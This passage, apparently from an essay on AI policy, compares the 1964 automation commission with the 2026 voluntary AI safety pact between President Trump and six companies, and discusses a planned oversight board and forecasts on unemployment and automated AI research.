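The 1964 commission had a broader membership than the 2026 talks. It included union leaders, a civil rights leader and businessmen, and they published their disagreements. The September agreement was between President Trump and six companies that make AI or the chips it runs on. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The board's value will depend heavily on whether it includes people with no stake in the industry and lets them dissent in public.

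A ten-year limit helped the old commission's members agree, but a new commission with the same limit would still face the hard question. Its ten years would run to 2036, well past the date in Amodei's warning about unemployment, and Hobbhahn told the Senate that fully automated AI researchers could arrive within two years.
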